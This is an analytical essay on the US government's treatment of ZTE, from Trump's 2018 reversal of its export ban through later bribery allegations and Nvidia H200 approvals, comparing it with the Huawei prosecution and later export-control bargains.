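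The date of the alleged bribery could decide whether it breached the settlement. One source told Freifeld and Lynch that the latest known act took place in 2018, without giving a month. If it happened after June 8, it fell within both the court's probation and the ten-year period set by BIS. If it happened earlier in the year, ZTE could argue that it did not count, because the condition applies to compliance "during this ten-year probationary period". BIS would have a simpler case if a corrupt deal also involved an illegal export of American goods.

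This overlap makes the bribery case harder to settle. If ZTE admitted to the Justice Department that it had paid a bribe in late 2018, that admission could give BIS the evidence for a new ban, so ZTE would have good reason to seek an agreement that covered both departments. Both Reuters sources said any deal would also need the Chinese government's approval.

ZTE's Hong Kong shares fell more than 12 percent the day after the report. *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ over foreign bribery allegations* (Rubenfeld, 2025) reported that the company confirmed it was talking to the Justice Department and said it would "resolutely defend its rights and interests". On August 21, 2026, ZTE said the talks were continuing but there had been "no material progress". A $1 billion payment would be larger than ZTE's 2025 profit of about 5.6 billion yuan, or roughly $820 million.

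### The approval to buy Nvidia chips

In July 2026, seven months after the report of a Commerce review, Reuters, citing documents and two anonymous sources, said Washington had cleared ZTE Kangxun to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running large AI models. Ferreira (2026) noted in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200 AI* that the approval did not guarantee ZTE Kangxun would get the chips, because Beijing still had the final say.

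Under the 2018 settlement, ZTE must meet all its probation conditions for BIS to grant any export licence involving the company and for that licence to remain valid. If ZTE breaks a condition, BIS may revoke any licence in which ZTE has an interest. BIS could therefore cancel the H200 approval without taking the escrow money or imposing the ten-year ban.

The approval suggests that by July 2026 BIS had either not found a breach or decided not to act on one. It does not clear ZTE of the bribery allegations, and BIS could still withdraw the approval if the investigation led to a finding that ZTE had broken the settlement.

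## Was law enforcement traded for diplomacy?

Trump's critics in 2018 made several different complaints. Some held that a president should not bargain over a legal penalty. Others feared that foreign governments would learn to use economic pressure to win leniency for their companies. Many members of Congress were angry mainly because ZTE, which they regarded as a spying risk, would survive. Good Authority, a political science website, observed that some critics mixed the security warnings with the enforcement of sanctions and the wider trade dispute. The complaints need separate answers because the administration's defence is much stronger against some than others.

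### A president bargaining over a penalty

Kevin Wolf, who launched the ZTE case as an assistant secretary of commerce under President Barack Obama, told the Financial Times that Trump's first tweet left him "speechless" (Meyer 2018, *Too Many Jobs in China Lost*). Wolf was highly confident that no president had ever intervened in a law-enforcement matter like this, and called the intervention "so outside the way the rules were set up".

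The White House at first played down the intervention. Press secretary Sarah Sanders said that Trump expected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to "exercise his independent judgement", although Trump had just announced that he had instructed Ross's department. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had examined the evidence, considered ZTE's reply and ruled that the company had broken its settlement. Sutherland (2019), in *The strange case of US v. ZTE*, therefore called the matter "quasi-judicial". He concluded that Trump had weakened sanctions enforcement by making it part of political, trade and even personal negotiations.

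Two senior members of Trump's administration reportedly had similar worries. In early 2020 The New York Times described a passage in Bolton's memoir about a conversation with Attorney General William Barr. According to the passage, Barr feared that Trump had "created the appearance that he had undue influence" over inquiries that would normally be independent, and cited Trump's talks with Xi about ZTE. The Justice Department disputed this account. Good Authority, discussing the report, found no evidence that Trump had given ZTE relief in exchange for a personal political advantage.

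Bolton told ABC News that a president might have a clear strategic reason to play down a criminal or regulatory proceeding, but that Trump had acted "off-the-cuff, on-the-whim" after a conversation with Xi, without consulting the departments concerned (ABC News' *Bolton dismisses Trump's tough talk on China*). Bolton's standard is more workable than an absolute ban on bargaining, since governments often lift sanctions as part of diplomatic agreements. Trump had some strategic reasons, but he promised relief before his departments had discussed it, so the reversal fails Bolton's test as well as Wolf's.

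### Whether BIS needed the trade talks

BIS could almost certainly have reached the June settlement lawfully without any trade talks. The 2017 settlement allowed it to activate the suspended penalties but did not require it to choose the ban. Ross told CNBC that his staff had recommended collecting the suspended $300 million instead, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Compliance Team Could Be Part of New ZTE Punishment* (2018). He said he "chose to do the stronger of the two remedies" to be sure of changing ZTE's behaviour.

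Ross's account helps the administration's case. The June settlement took more than three times as much cash from ZTE as his staff had proposed, and added the escrow, the dismissals and the outside overseer. Those terms would probably have looked severe if BIS had announced them in April instead of the ban.

After Trump's first tweet, Douglas Jacobson, a lawyer for some of ZTE's suppliers, told the BBC that there was "no legal mechanism" for what Trump had promised. BIS soon used a new settlement to do it, the same kind of agreement it had used in 2017. But Jacobson was right that ZTE could not simply resume business.

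Diplomacy may still have affected which terms ZTE could accept. Wang wrote in *Xi Jinping's ZTE concession to Donald Trump still haunts Chinese negotiators* that Xi had reportedly agreed to let people chosen by the United States work inside the company. Such American enforcement demands reminded Beijing of China's past humiliations by Western powers. If ZTE needed Beijing's approval to accept an American overseer, contact between the two presidents may have helped BIS get a stronger settlement than it could have got alone. That would be a good reason to discuss the terms with Beijing, but it would not explain why Trump promised relief as a favour to Xi before anyone had agreed on them.

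### What the severity of the terms can justify

Ross defended the settlement as punishment, calling it "the strictest and largest fine" his department had ever brought against an export-control violator, in an interview quoted by MPR News (2018). He told CNBC that replacing ZTE's leaders, fining it again and keeping the power to shut it down would be "a very, very powerful deterrent to other bad actors". Amanda DeBusk, a former Commerce official, called the monitoring unprecedented but "a good precedent for this situation", because ZTE was a repeat offender (Truthdig's *U.S., Chinese Telecommunications Firm Make a Deal*).

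Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro promised that one more offence after the settlement would close ZTE. "It's going to be 'three strikes you're out' on ZTE," he said. Trump was still calling the settlement "an amazing deal" in 2020.

The administration also pointed to ZTE's American suppliers. Ross said on June 7 that ZTE's purchases from Qualcomm and others "went into consideration", according to live notes by ForexLive (2018). Protecting suppliers is a respectable reason for easing a penalty. American prosecutors routinely consider harm to innocent employees and business partners when deciding how to punish a company, and BIS could have done the same without hearing from Xi.

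These are replies to critics who thought ZTE had been punished too lightly. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said the fine was "a tiny fraction of its revenue", but the $1 billion was about 6 percent of ZTE's 2017 revenue. Wyden also called the settlement a "green light" for more sales to Iran and North Korea, although under its terms ZTE could face a longer ban for such sales.

But Wolf objected to the president's reason for reopening the case, and a harsh settlement does not change that reason. If Trump had made the penalty heavier to put pressure on Xi, ZTE could have objected on the same grounds, since its punishment would again have depended on something other than its conduct.

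Ross responded to this objection by denying any connection with trade. He told CNBC that his part in the China negotiations was "quite separate and apart from enforcement", as FreightWaves reported, and that his department brought enforcement actions almost every week. His claim is believable as a description of the settlement's terms, which did not depend on Chinese trade policy. It is not believable as a description of the decision to offer them, because Ross had been in Beijing discussing Chinese purchases only days before BIS and ZTE signed, and both Trump and Navarro had publicly contradicted him.

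### Economic pressure from other governments

A former Obama official, quoted by Good Authority, warned that other countries would now see every American enforcement case as something to bargain over. They could impose a tariff or restrict access to their markets, then offer to stop in return for better treatment. Adam Segal, an expert on China and cybersecurity at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Washington Post that he was "flabbergasted" by Trump's willingness to bargain.

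Ashley Craig (2018), a trade lawyer at Venable, thought that if sanctions violators could always hope for political relief, the uncertainty could cause chaos even for companies that fully complied.

China reportedly used the Qualcomm review as leverage in May 2018, which fits the official's warning. Samm Sacks, a technology policy specialist, argued in CSIS's *Beyond the Whiplash of the ZTE Deal* that the settlement had damaged American credibility by confirming that sanctions were negotiable. She accepted that lifting sanctions was not unusual, but considered the speed of the process unprecedented.

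Axios' *Trump's trade war* (2018) raised another possibility, that Ross had invited the pressure by choosing such an extreme penalty. Chris Johnson, a former CIA analyst of China, said that Ross's options ranged "from a handslap to breaking them as a company". On this view, China might have tolerated a milder punishment but made ZTE a priority once the ban threatened to destroy it. This is plausible, since China had let ZTE pay $892 million in 2017 without a comparable dispute. The case suggests that a penalty a foreign government cannot accept is harder to keep out of diplomacy, whoever is president.

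China did not win outright, either. Wang described the overseer as a concession that Chinese negotiators still regretted a year later. A government considering similar pressure would have seen that such pressure could save a company from collapse, but not from a record fine or close American supervision.

David Dollar, an economist at the Brookings Institution, wrote in *Trump's hot-cold stance on China* that it would take time to see whether the economic and security gains justified the concession. By the end of July, Washington had gained little from the reversal, and the risk that Segal and others feared remained.

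### ZTE as a security risk

American suspicion of ZTE predated the export case. In 2012 the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee questioned its ownership and its ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and by May 2018 the Pentagon had stopped shops on military bases from selling its phones. Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, wrote that the settlement might stop sales to Iran and North Korea, which was "good", but would "do nothing to keep us safe" from espionage, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues there was "absolutely no good reason that ZTE should get a second chance".

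Rubio was right about the settlement, but the ban had not been a security measure either. It restricted what ZTE could buy but not what it could sell to Americans, so it would have reduced the risk of spying only by destroying the company.

Rubio welcomed that result and later said he had fought "to put ZTE out of business". But if Trump was wrong to ease the ban to help trade talks, it is hard to see why Congress should have kept it to remove a suspected spying risk, since both use a legal penalty for a purpose unrelated to the offence. Restricting purchases of ZTE's products would have dealt with that risk more directly.

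### The attempt to restore the ban

On June 7, the day BIS and ZTE signed, Rubio and Schumer joined senators Tom Cotton and Chris Van Hollen in proposing an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have restored the penalties on ZTE and barred federal agencies from buying or leasing its equipment and services or subsidising it with grants and loans. On June 18, the Senate passed the bill, including the ban, by 85 votes to 10.

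The House's version restricted only federal purchases, so the two chambers had to agree on one text. The White House lobbied heavily against restoring the ban. On July 19, six days after BIS lifted the ban, the negotiators agreed not to restore it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018) reported.

Congressional sources gave a budgetary explanation in Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018). The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the government would lose $1.3 billion from ZTE's fine if Congress restored the ban, and Congress would have to find that money elsewhere. One source accepted the estimate but suspected that Democrats were "happy to use CBO as cover", because Congress could have found the money. ZTE had already paid $1 billion of the fine, so the government would have lost most of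 the $1.3 billion only if it had to return that payment.

Rubio blamed the outcome on a bargain over another bill. That week Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and Republican lawmakers had agreed to strengthen national security reviews of foreign investment in the United States. "They had to cave on #ZTE in order to get it," Rubio wrote. If he was right, Congress also gave up ZTE's penalty for an unrelated goal, though a domestic one. Van Hollen called the outcome "weak and shameful", and Schumer said Xi and the Chinese government were "the big winners".

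Trump signed the defence law on August 13, 2018. Its Section 889 bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on ZTE or Huawei technology for an essential function, and from contracting with companies that use it in this way. It also restricts using federal grants and loans to buy such technology. Congress had addressed part of Rubio's security concern without restoring the penalty, so ZTE could still buy American parts.

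### The Huawei prosecution

Axios suggested in May 2018 that China could build on the reversal to free Huawei, which was also under investigation for sanctions violations. After describing the ZTE decision, Bolton later wrote that in 2019 Trump "offered to reverse criminal prosecution against Huawei" if it would help the trade deal, according to Capacity Media.

Of the later cases, Huawei's most resembles ZTE's, because American authorities had accused the company of specific offences, including sanctions violations. But the reported offer would have gone further, since Huawei had not yet stood trial, while ZTE had admitted its violations and paid heavily for them before Trump intervened.

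The prosecution continued through the rest of Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency, and into Trump's second term. On November 24, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating Iran sanctions, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The jury found them guilty on 10 of 12 counts and acquitted them of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei plans to appeal. It could face billions of dollars in penalties at its sentencing in September 2027, Sisak and Neumeister (2026) reported in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*.

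The conviction is evidence against the prediction that ZTE's rescue would let China free Huawei too. It does not disprove Bolton's account, since Trump could have made an offer that came to nothing. The Commerce Department delayed wider export restrictions on Huawei before the first trade deal, according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2025), but those restrictions were separate from the criminal case.

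### The rule on affiliates

In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's licence requirement to firms at least half owned by companies on the list. The data firm Wirescreen estimated that this would raise the number of restricted China-related parties from about 1,300 to more than 20,000. China responded with broad new controls on rare earths, minerals that carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which both governments paused their new measures.

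The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to January 10, 2027.

*In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths* quotes Christopher Padilla, an export-control official under President George W. Bush, as saying that American officials had always refused to discuss export controls in trade negotiations. "Export controls have now become a tradable item in the relationship," he said. In a letter to Trump quoted by MeriTalk, eight Democratic senators led by Wyden similarly contrasted him with earlier presidents who had refused to bargain over national security controls.

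Padilla dated the break with precedent to 2025, not 2018. That makes sense if the ZTE ban and the affiliates rule are different kinds of measure. BIS imposed the ban on ZTE after the company broke a settlement, whereas the affiliates rule covers thousands of firms whether or not they have broken any law. Suspending the rule therefore does not excuse a proven violator, though it affects far more companies.

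The truce does resemble the ZTE case in another way, because China used economic pressure and won relief from an American export restriction, as the former Obama official had warned governments would. But China had much stronger leverage in 2025. Its rare-earth controls had halted some production lines, and some analysts thought the administration had little choice. China might well have used that leverage even if Trump had never helped ZTE.

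### Nvidia's sales to China

In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China its H20, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed the decision in July as part of what it called negotiations over rare earths, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump's unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks*. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.

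Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on December 1, 2026, that "President Trump started at 50 percent" (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang suggested 15 percent and accepted Trump's decision on 25. Files that a House committee released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms.

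Critics of the H20 agreement mostly saw it as setting a precedent, not following ZTE's. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) called it "in many ways an unprecedented move". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Liza Tobin, a former China director on Trump's National Security Council, as saying that "major corporations can pay a fee and get rid of" security restrictions. RANE did draw a parallel with Trump's first term, but to the delayed restrictions on Huawei rather than to ZTE.

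In both export-control cases, Trump personally discussed how much the company should pay. But ZTE paid a fine for violations it had admitted, while Nvidia pays a percentage of sales for permission to export. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned in Fortune (2025) that such a deal "incentivizes the government to grant licenses". ZTE's fine gave the government no such financial incentive.

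The administration also defends the chip sales on different grounds. Trump and his allies argue that keeping China dependent on American technology helps American companies stay ahead. In January 2026, when BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). Such changes can be a sound reason to revise a general rule, whether or not they justified the H200 decision. They could not have justified easing ZTE's ban, because BIS had imposed it for false statements.
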